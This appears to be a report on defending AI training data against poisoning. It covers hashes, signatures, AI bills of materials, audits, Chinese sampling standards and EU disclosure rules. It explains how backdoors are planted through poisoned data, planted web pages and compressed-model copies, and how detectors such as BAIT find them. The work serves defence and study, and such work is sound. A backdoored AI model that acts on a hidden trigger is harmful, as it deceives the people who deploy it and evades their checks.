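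A provenance record is most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer learns in June that a labeller has been writing harmful answers since March. A full record lets the developer find every example from the labeller's account, restore the earlier versions and identify the models trained on the harmful examples. Otherwise, it may have to discard the whole dataset. The agencies accept that developers sometimes need to delete old material, although deletion conflicts with a strictly append-only design. One compromise is to erase the content but keep its hash and a note of the deletion.

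### Catching a swapped image

Hashes work best against attackers who buy expired domains. Suppose a curator finds a photograph of a lighthouse on a hobbyist's website. The curator downloads it, computes its hash and publishes the web address, the caption "lighthouse" and the hash. Two years later the domain has expired, and an attacker buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. A researcher's download program fetches the new picture, computes its hash and discards the file because the hash doesn't match the published one. The attacker cannot make a chosen picture match the old hash.

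The curator has to compute the hashes before the attack. If a curator added hashes to an old list by downloading everything again today, those hashes would match whatever the new owners of expired domains were serving.

A rule that obliged curators to publish hashes would achieve little unless downloaders also had to check them. The NSA and its partners ask for both. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that only two, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes. Most of the scripts people used to download those two did not check the hashes. The researchers therefore added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the download requests they had logged.

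A hash also rejects harmless changes. If the hobbyist had kept the site and only compressed its pictures to save space, the lighthouse picture would still have failed the check. Carlini and colleagues call the protection against swapped files perfect but acknowledge that it can make a dataset less useful. The agencies advise curators to download the items again from time to time and to remove or flag any that have changed. To keep a changed picture, a curator has to look at it and publish a new hash, which is slow for a list of 400 million.

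### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the key holder approved this exact version of a file, but not that the file was harmless when it was signed. An attacker may have poisoned the data before an honest curator signed it, or the curator may be the attacker.

Signatures can also cover the wrong file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantised models, which are compressed copies that need less memory. The original developer may sign the full-size model, but a third party usually makes the compressed copy that people run, and that third party could insert a backdoor and still validly sign the result. The best check would be to repeat the compression and see whether it produces the same file. Liu and Tsai examined the 198 qualifying collections among the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, the main public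 site for sharing models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the process, but the gap looks fixable. For four collections that disclosed more than most, the researchers supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

Training data also goes through conversions. A developer may start with a signed copy of Wikipedia, then strip out the formatting, remove duplicates and filter what is left. The curator's signature does not cover the result. The developer needs to sign the output and keep the cleaning program and its settings so that an auditor can repeat the work. Repeating it exactly would still reproduce any poison in the original data. Liu and Tsai acknowledge the same limit for a model that was malicious before compression.

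### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice on these tools is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the NSA and partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The guidance is advisory and is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which a system's inputs gradually diverge from the data it learned from. It recommends ten practices for all data that AI systems use.

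| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Bearing on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Prefer authoritative sources and keep a signed, append-only record of origins and changes | Helps to trace bad data and everything derived from it |
| Integrity in storage and transit | Compare hashes | Reveals changes since the reference hash |
| Digital signatures | Sign originals and revisions, using methods that should withstand quantum computers | Identifies who approved each version |
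| Trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated environments, on networks that trust no user or device by default | Makes tampering during processing harder |
| Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity and restrict access to match | Helps if the restrictions cover writing as well as reading |
| Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing | Some protection in transit; otherwise mainly secrecy |
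| Secure storage | Use devices that meet a US standard for cryptographic equipment | Slight |
| Privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise or train without pooling data | Slight, and unpooled data is harder to inspect |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | None |
| Continuing risk assessment | Reassess threats regularly, using standard frameworks | Indirect |

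Provenance, hashes and signatures come first in the list and matter most for protecting against data poisoning. The advice on encryption, storage, privacy and deletion would be much the same in a guide to preventing leaks.

The agencies also recommend that buyers of outside data check it on arrival for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, refuse to store anything suspicious, and sign what they accept. For images and other media, they recommend content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits that are attached to the file. They warn that these details cannot establish whether the content is true.

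Some of the agencies' technical advice looks weaker now. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues' results, published later the same year, suggest that this would do little against a backdoor. The agencies also propose distinguishing drift from an attack by how quickly performance changes, since drift usually lowers it gradually while an attack tends to cause an abrupt change. This check could miss a backdoor because it causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger.

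The agencies expect developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) to make every effort to remove malicious data, but write that precise filtering methods are "currently impractical to prescribe" and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, curators and model developers would describe their filters and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

This admission is in tension with the agencies' advice on certification. They urge buyers to "strongly consider" demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's dataset or model is free from known compromised data. They ask more of curators, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Curators cannot know this about web-scale data if nobody can prescribe a reliable way to find such material.

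### AI bills of materials

Manufacturers use a bill of materials to list the parts in a product. Software companies adopted the idea so that customers can look up which of their programs contain a component when someone finds a flaw in it. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the list to models and datasets in a machine-readable form. With a good AIBOM, a company that hears of a poisoned dataset could find the affected models in minutes.

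Usually the developer fills in the list, and outsiders have to trust it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the training platform write the record instead. An engineer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings through a restricted interface, and cannot run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the inputs, the software used and the outputs. It then hashes the files, links inputs to outputs in a signed statement and signs the whole inventory. Anyone with the platform's public key can check that the inventory is genuine and that a given dataset is the one the platform used. An engineer would have to break into the platform to train on one dataset and name another.

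In small tests on a single computer, training took between 13 seconds and just under four minutes, and producing the record added about 0.4 seconds each time. The team varied the length of training but not the size of the dataset, even though hashing takes longer for larger datasets. The inventory file stayed small even for larger datasets and models. The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, and it bans custom code, which would be a serious obstacle for a laboratory that writes new training software every week. The team suggests that specialised hardware could eventually let users run their own code safely.

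Vandendriessche and colleagues state that a valid but poisoned dataset would evade detection because the platform checks a dataset's structure, not the intent behind it. The inventory would then identify the dataset accurately without showing that it was poisoned.

Safronov and colleagues aim to cover more of a model's lifecycle with TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials). Each dataset has a record of its name, location, hash, licence and time of last access. Another record groups the datasets for a training run and links them to the training code and the resulting model. Further records cover the software that runs the finished model. Whoever is responsible for each component signs its record, so a user can follow the signatures from a deployed model back to the data.

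TAIBOM's designers compared it on paper with model cards, which are descriptions that developers write for their models, and with SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main inventory formats. They considered four uses: declaring training data, detecting poisoning, detecting tampering with the finished system and tracing software flaws. They rated TAIBOM best for all four, but they chose the criteria themselves and ran no attacks. Their criticism that CycloneDX offers weak guarantees also seems harsh, since AIBoMGen produces signed CycloneDX files.

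TAIBOM's claim to detect poisoning can hold only for poison added after the data was signed, because it works by comparing hashes. Poison that was there from the start has a valid hash and signature. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not mean secure, and that the system depends on honest dataset providers. They also leave open how to withdraw signatures after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, which is when customers would need the system most.

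### Adoption by 2026

Standards for AI inventories are well ahead of their use. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how SPDX gained fields for datasets and training. They checked the design against regulations and six industry uses, interviewed practitioners and carried out one industrial case study. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" for AI inventories, though it states that they are not mandatory. For each dataset, the elements include a hash, the data's origin and how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled. The inventory itself should carry its author's signature.

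In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call the practical use of AIBOMs "nascent". Several companies sell tools to create them, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. They see no consensus on what an inventory must contain, and they criticise the G7 list because an optional minimum cannot serve as a baseline. They also point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The fields on data origin will therefore often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson propose that the inventory mark each such gap as a known unknown, so that buyers can at least see it.

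Public models are poorly documented as well. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a standard tool to build inventories for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, from what their publishers had posted. The inventories averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named any dataset, and a name provides much less information about provenance than a hash or a history. Almost every inventory had a description entry, but only 211 of these contained more than placeholder text. Some gaps may be due to the tool failing to extract information. Because the researchers generated the inventories themselves, the study also cannot show how many publishers provide their own.

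Signing has spread further for models than for datasets. Liu and Tsai report that Sigstore now has a version for models and that the chipmaker NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue. *Sentry* (2025) is a research system for authenticating both datasets and models. It focuses on computing hashes because the files are so large. Nobody appears to have counted how many widely used datasets carry a signature. The six curators who began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues' warning remain among the clearest examples of adoption for training data.

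### What a supplier can honestly certify

A curator can truthfully attest to its own actions. It can state when and from which sites it collected the data, publish a hash for each item, list the filters it ran, and report how many planted test examples they caught. It can also disclose who was able to change the data and which parts nobody examined. These statements can be checked, at least in principle. However, a curator can only guess whether any of a billion web pages is malicious, so it cannot truthfully certify that none are.

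A promise that a dataset contains no "known" poison is honest but weak, because a supplier that has never looked for poison can truthfully make it. A supplier that searches and finds something suspicious has to disclose it or spend money removing it, so the wording gives suppliers a reason not to look. Suppliers also have few public records of poisoned datasets to check against. And because the promise covers only what the supplier knew when it signed, it doesn't oblige the supplier to disclose what it learns later.

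A supplier's certification would be stronger if it covered what a reasonable search would have found and specified that search. The supplier might certify that it had checked every file against the curator's hashes, trained a small model on the data and tested that model for unexpected behaviour. It would attach the results and agree to report any problems it found later. This would not guarantee clean data, since a backdoor may escape all the tests, but the supplier would have to look for problems before certifying the data.

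Putting such statements in a contract lets the buyer hold the supplier to them. Friedman and Leiserson observe that a product that departs from its bill of materials can be a breach of contract on its face. If a supplier promises the files on a signed list, the buyer can check for a breach by hashing the delivered files and comparing the results with the list. A breach of a promise of "no known compromised data" is harder to prove because the buyer would need evidence of what the supplier's staff knew, and that evidence is in the supplier's own emails. Proving a breach does not settle how much the buyer could recover in damages.

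Friedman and Leiserson's model clause for government contracts requires the supplier to keep an inventory of every component, including datasets, in enough detail that the supplier can promptly assess newly discovered problems. The clause does not require the supplier to hand over the inventory, so the customer has to rely on the supplier's word that it exists. Friedman and Leiserson think that contract law and penalties for false claims can reduce this risk if the requirements are clear. They worry that vague requirements would give suppliers too little reason to collect the data, and that different demands from every customer would lead companies to oppose the whole idea.

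Contracts work best for buyers with bargaining power. A defence ministry can insist on hashes, test results and a duty to report, while a small company may have to accept a large AI supplier's standard terms. Free datasets usually come with a licence that disclaims all warranties. To extend certification to these users, a government could include a standard set of questions in its own purchasing, in the hope that suppliers will publish their answers for everyone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) already tells organisations to request component inventories when they buy software, including AI software.

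### The other four cases

Hashes offer much less protection when the copy that the curator hashes already contains bad data. In the timed-edit case, a signed Wikipedia snapshot is an authentic copy of a page that was false for a few minutes. Provenance records can help because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article. A developer could record which revision of each article it took, wait a week, and replace any revisions that volunteers had since undone with earlier text, though this would miss edits that the volunteers didn't notice.

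The NSA and its partners point out that a web crawl has no original, curated copy whose hashes a developer could use to check later downloads for planted pages. A record of each page's address and collection date lets a developer remove planted pages once somebody has exposed the campaign that planted them, but it is less useful for discovering a campaign. A thousand comments promoting a company would appear in the record under a thousand unrelated websites, with nothing to show that one person wrote them all.

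Signatures and append-only records protect data against insiders once somebody has approved it. If an employee swaps a file after that, the new file will not match what was signed or recorded. An employee who poisons data as part of their job leaves their signature on it. This may deter people who expect an investigation, but it does not deter an intruder who uses an employee's stolen key, and the signature can direct suspicion at that employee. A platform like AIBoMGen would also make it hard for an employee to substitute a dataset just before training, unless the employee administers the platform.

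A supplier's signature protects the customer from impostors and from tampering during delivery, but not from poisoned data that the supplier included or overlooked. Once someone finds the poisoned data, an inventory can shorten the response, but it has to be detailed. Removing a single record changes a dataset's hash, so a customer searching for the hash of the poisoned dataset would miss every edited copy. To find those copies, the customer needs an inventory with a hash for each item or a reliable note of which dataset each copy came from. Friedman and Leiserson count such lineage among the details that are hard to record consistently. A customer who finds every affected model must still retrain or replace each one, because deleting the poisoned records does not change a model that has already learned from them.

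## Audits of datasets, processes and models

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines it against stated criteria and reports the findings. A supplier's certificate, by contrast, relies on the supplier's account of its own work. Engineers' checks of a dataset they built are useful, but they are not audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, done by a company's own audit team, from external audits, done by outside firms, researchers or official bodies. Internal auditors can often see more, but companies rarely publish their findings, and outsiders tend not to regard these auditors as independent.

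An auditor concerned about data poisoning can inspect the data, check the process that handled it, or test the model that learned from it.

| Audit | What the auditor needs to see | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Data inspection | The exact version of the dataset used for training, with any hashes and source records | Particular bad items, or an estimate of how common a visible fault is |
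| Process audit | Permission lists, change logs, approvals, cleaning programs, filter tests, and staff to interview | Whether controls existed and whether people followed them over a given period |
| Model test | The finished model, preferably with its parameters, and similar models for comparison | Signs of a backdoor, or misbehaviour that a test happened to provoke |

Each audit also needs checkable criteria. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard measures of dataset quality as one of the main obstacles to auditing AI. "Free from poison" is a poor criterion because nobody has a reliable test for it. "Every file matches the curator's hash" and "a second person approved every change" are much better because two competent auditors would reach the same answer.

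### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose that a dataset contains N documents, of which k are poisoned, and an auditor reads n documents chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

The term in brackets is the chance that a single draw misses the poison, and the auditor finds nothing only if all n draws miss. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the dataset.

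In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model. If a dataset of a billion documents contained that many, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, an auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents, which would take one person roughly 100 working years to read at a minute each.

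A sample of 12 million documents would contain three poisoned ones on average, which gives a 95% chance of catching at least one if the reviewer recognises every poisoned document. If the reviewer recognised only one in ten, the auditor would need to sample about 120 million documents for the same chance. The required sample also grows in proportion to the dataset, so an auditor who reads the same number of documents every year becomes less likely to find a poisoned one as training sets expand.

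Sampling is far more useful for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would contain about ten of them, and a reviewer who recognises only one in ten poisoned examples would have a 63% chance of noticing at least one. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend most of their reading time on the small datasets used late in training.

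Software can read every document, but a program that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about a million in a dataset of a billion. People would then have to sort through those to find at most 250 poisoned documents. Poisoned data can also pass screening without being flagged. An auditor who finds no faults can therefore report that result, which faults they looked for and how they looked, but not that the dataset is safe.

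Common faults are much easier to measure than rare ones. The accuracy of an estimated percentage depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset's size. If 5% of a dataset is unsuitable, a random sample of 4,000 items will usually give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true figure, whether the dataset has a million items or a billion.

### China's sampling rules

China appears to have the most detailed official sampling rules for training data, and they measure common faults of this kind. The rules are set out in two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, covers generative AI services as a whole, and the agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), numbered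 GB/T 45652, covers training data in more detail. GB/T marks a recommended standard, but GB/T 45654 is meant to support the government's filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion.

Both standards contain the same basic test. An assessor picks at least 4,000 items at random and checks them by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The standard for services applies the test separately to text, images, audio and video. It also requires providers to sample every source before and after collecting from it, and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

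These audits are meant mainly to catch unlawful or politically unacceptable content. The standard for services lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, several forms of discrimination, and infringement of copyright or privacy. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation that mostly uses "safety". According to a translator's note, the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. When CSET introduced an earlier draft of the standard for training data, it pointed out that the draft's idea of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

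The checks are suited to detecting widespread unlawful content. If 5% of a dataset were unlawful, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 unlawful items, while the pass mark allows only 160. Such a dataset would pass roughly once in 500 attempts. But if 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, the manual sample would almost never include one. The software check would cover 100 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones, but it screens for prohibited content and allows two million failures. A dataset could therefore easily pass both checks and still contain enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor.

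The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard for training data recommends that providers look for poisoned data and repair or remove it. It covers attacks on a model's overall performance as well as attacks that cause errors on particular inputs. The assessor checks the system logs for evidence that the provider did this, but the item is optional, so a provider can ignore it and still comply. The standard for services requires providers to inspect finished models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for instance by fine-tuning the model again. This offers limited assurance because nobody can yet confirm that a backdoor is gone.

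Some of the less prominent rules would probably do more against poisoning than the sampling test. Providers must record the web address of each item they collect. They may use bought data only if the seller makes commitments about its source, quality and safety and supplies evidence for them. People who label data may not also review those labels. An assessor can check compliance with all of these rules from records, without recognising a poisoned document.

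Providers may assess themselves or hire a third party, but only a third-party assessment is clearly an audit. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard for services, says in an editors' note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China's AI industry.

### Checking the process

A process audit checks far fewer items than a data inspection. A developer with a billion documents may have made only 2,000 changes to its cleaning programs, source lists and permissions in a year. If 50 of those changes lacked a second person's approval, a random sample of 100 changes would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The fault is also easy to recognise, because the auditor only has to check whether the approval is in the record.

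The auditor should compare records that different people keep. For example, checking the list of active accounts against the payroll will show whether a departed contractor can still write to the training store. The auditor can also choose one batch from a finished training run and trace it back to its source, asking at each step who could have changed it. Tamper-evident logs and digital signatures make this evidence much stronger.

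Interviews can reveal practices that would not be obvious from records such as permission lists. For example, an engineer may explain that everyone shares one login when a deadline is close, or that a manager approves changes in bulk.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditing the whole company. They warn against judging overall risk from one component, such as a single model tested in isolation, because harm also arises from hardware, management and systems used only internally. Their proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Their main examples of information security risks are the theft of a model and of user data. Anyone commissioning such an audit because of concerns about data poisoning would need to put write access and changes to training data explicitly in scope, or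 the auditor might examine only leaks.

Many developers are not ready for an audit. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry often treat documenting training data as slow, optional and unnecessary, and that labelling irregularities then go unnoticed, especially in data from outside vendors. An auditor who cannot find out who labelled a dataset should report that as a failure in itself. The prospect of an audit can also lead developers to improve their records. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

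A good process does not guarantee good data, because a developer may control every permission and approve every change and still download a page that somebody wrote to mislead its model. Companies can also learn to produce the paperwork without taking the care it is supposed to show, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing will become a box-ticking exercise. One protection is for auditors to test the filters with planted samples as well as read the policy on them.

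### Testing the finished model

A customer who buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data or visit the company that made it. TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, approached the problem from this customer's position. Reese and colleagues write that its teams concentrated on trained models and that searching datasets for poison was largely outside its scope.

To test backdoor detectors, the programme's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Some were small networks for spotting malicious software, others classified images or answered questions, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The testers ran each package offline on models that the team had never seen and published the scores.

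One measure of the detectors' performance was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the team had many similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave consistently. It needs much more computing power but handled larger models better.

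Reese and colleagues list the results of trigger inversion in 17 rounds of testing, with scores from 0.61 to 1.00. One team had the lowest score, on image classifiers, while two other teams scored 0.90 and 0.93 in the same round. The only listed result for models that detect malicious network traffic was 0.71. In the language-model round, two teams scored 1.00.

One of them, led by Purdue University, used a method called BAIT, which does not need to guess the trigger. Many backdoors teach a model to produce a fixed sentence. After this training, each word of the sentence makes the next unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most probable continuations. If the probability stays very high for a whole sentence, the model is suspect. In the team's wider test on 125 language models, about half of them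 backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

These high scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on today's leading systems. The programme did not test the largest models, advanced reasoning models or agents. Its language models also had backdoors that were easy to set off, because the testers admitted a model to the round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They later tried the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on a set of 12 models, including some with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the set was so small. In a separate round on question answering, less reliable backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

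Detectors also wrongly flagged clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their data, and many were tuned too closely to the models used to develop them. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could also disrupt detection. An auditor of a frontier model would not have a set of similar models, half of them known to be poisoned, on which to tune a detector. Reese and colleagues conclude that the huge range of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models.

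False alarms would matter more in practice than in the TrojAI competition, where half the models have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An alarm would then be a reason to investigate further, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof of sabotage.

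An auditor can also question a model and observe its behavior without examining its parameters, but this seldom exposes a backdoor that requires a trigger. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests after a certain phrase, it generally still refused them after a similar phrase, so an auditor who guessed almost the right phrase would have seen nothing unusual. Standard tests would also have missed the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built.

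Poison that works without a trigger is easier to find than poison that needs one. If planted comments have made a model prefer one car maker, an auditor can have the model compare many pairs of companies and check whether it consistently favors one. The auditor still has to think of testing cars, and a consistent preference may come from a lot of sincere praise in the training data rather than from planted comments.

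### Who appoints the auditor

The European Union requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and American legislators have proposed audit bills, but audits of frontier models still depend largely on private agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such tests are valuable, but when they take place shortly before release, the developer has already trained the model on whatever data it had.

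When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the next contract if it reports too many problems. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For instance, an insurer or a large customer could appoint the auditor, or developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire one.

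Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from the proposal, but the conflict of interest they describe is still real. A lack of expertise may be the harder constraint at first. Few firms understand both financial-style auditing and how training data is constructed, so they may need to work in consortia.

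### Access and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is the best current practice, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A poisoning audit at the lower levels therefore depends on the company handing over the real dataset and honest records.

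Companies do not always cooperate in good faith. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public advertisement library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have found with searches Meta had not anticipated.

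A company can change the result of an audit by altering a few of its model's answers. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who tests whether a model favours one of two groups by sending it 400 cases, half from each group. The company can hide a gap that is one percentage point over the limit by changing two answers. To detect this, the auditor might include cases for which they already know the model's genuine answer. By the researchers' formula, even 100 such cases, indistinguishable from the rest, would expose the changes only 39% of the time.

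One proposed solution is to make the company commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique to read some of the answers without revealing which ones. A company that wants to cheat has to falsify many more answers and is more likely to be caught. The method addresses questions such as fairness, but it would not find a backdoor whose trigger the auditor does not know.

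A simpler version of the idea would help with data inspections. The developer gives the auditor a hash of every document before the auditor picks a random sample, so the developer cannot remove an awkward document after learning that the auditor will read it. The auditor also needs evidence that the training run used those documents, because otherwise the developer could prepare a clean dataset solely for inspection.

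Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Training data may include personal information, licensed books and trade secrets, and a description of the filters would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Confidentiality is easier to protect in a process audit because the auditor can check most permissions and approvals without reading the training data. Some researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would let a company show it trained a model properly while keeping the data secret. Godinot and colleagues cite one for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and caution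 that such methods may need a lot of computing power.

### How often, and what follows a failure

Brundage and colleagues want audits to be "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They suggest automated monitoring of whatever changes daily, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

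Findings about training data go out of date at different rates. An inspection of a frozen dataset remains valid as long as the hash stays the same, although better methods may later reveal something the auditor missed. A finding about permissions can be out of date within a week. It is sensible for developers to review data for poisoning again when, for example, they take on a new supplier, change the filters or start any training run that will produce a model for release. Reviewing the data before training costs far less than discovering a fault afterwards, when the developer may have to retrain the model.

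An audit has little force unless failing it has consequences. Under the Chinese standards, a provider may not train on a source that exceeds the 5% limit, and it must discard a whole batch of labelled data if a sample contains unlawful material. In frontier AI, most of the pressure would have to come from customers, insurers and government buyers. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits a condition of public contracts, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, but not influence the conclusions.

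Before the audit starts, the auditor and the developer should agree on how the developer will respond to each kind of finding. If the auditor finds a poisoned document, the developer should set aside everything from the same source and trace where it went. If approvals are missing, the developer needs to repair the control and re-examine the data that changed while they were missing. An alarm from a backdoor detector should delay a release while someone investigates, but given the rate of false alarms, it shouldn't be enough on its own to reject the model. If investigators confirm a backdoor, the safest course is to go back to a version of the model saved before the poisoned data entered training.

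### Which audit for which case

Inspecting the data works very well against poisoning through expired domains if the curator recorded hashes at the start. Software can compare every file with its hash, so the auditor does not need to sample files or recognise a poisoned image. A short check of the process should confirm that the download program rejected files that failed the comparison.

False edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot call mainly for a process audit. The auditor needs to know when the snapshot was made, whether anyone could have predicted when each page would be copied, and whether the developer allowed time for volunteers to undo false edits. The auditor can also search Wikipedia's public history for text that volunteers removed soon after the snapshot, but reading a random selection of articles would add little.

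A process audit is also the best choice against insiders, since it examines who could change the data and who did. The auditor should come from outside the company if senior staff could be responsible. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough that the auditor can also sample them carefully, concentrating on records from accounts that behaved unusually.

The right audit of a supplier depends on what it sells. The buyer of a base model often has the parameters but not the training data. TrojAI's detectors address this situation, so testing the model is worthwhile despite the test's limits. The buyer of a dataset can inspect it on arrival and ask for a recent external audit of the supplier's process. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. One thorough audit of a large supplier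 could serve thousands of customers who could not carry out their own.

Dataset, process and model audits are all poorly suited to detecting planted pages. Sampling is likely to miss the poisoned documents because there are so few of them, the developer's staff may have followed every rule, and a model test may miss the trigger. The most useful checks are probably to measure how many test documents get through the filters and to question the finished model on subjects where someone has a motive to bias it, such as products, companies and elections. A backdoor introduced through planted pages could still pass all three audits.

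## Public disclosure and incident reporting

An audit report goes to the developer and sometimes to a regulator. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes or passes on. A developer may have a duty to tell the public what it trained a model on, business customers what they need to know to use the model, and an authority when something has gone wrong.

Public disclosure and incident reporting serve people with different needs. Current law on training data mostly serves people like a novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her books. A bank that built an assistant on the model needs to be told within days if a dataset used to train it turns out to be poisoned, and which versions are affected. A regulator needs enough detail about the incident to prevent the same thing from happening elsewhere.

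### The European training summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning but not text that a model only looks up while answering.

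| Part of the summary | What the reader learns | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, release date and any model it modifies | Identifies models that may have inherited a poisoned base |
| Overall data | Types of data, languages, latest collection date, and size within very broad ranges (for text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens) | Almost none |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the rest | Shows who used a dataset once somebody has found poison in it |
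| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences, and for which types of data | None; the suppliers stay anonymous |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description | Little |
| Crawled pages | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, collection period, kinds of site, and the largest domains | Lets outsiders check whether a listed domain has changed hands |
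| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | Shows that ordinary users could influence training |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Helps to trace a poisoned generator |
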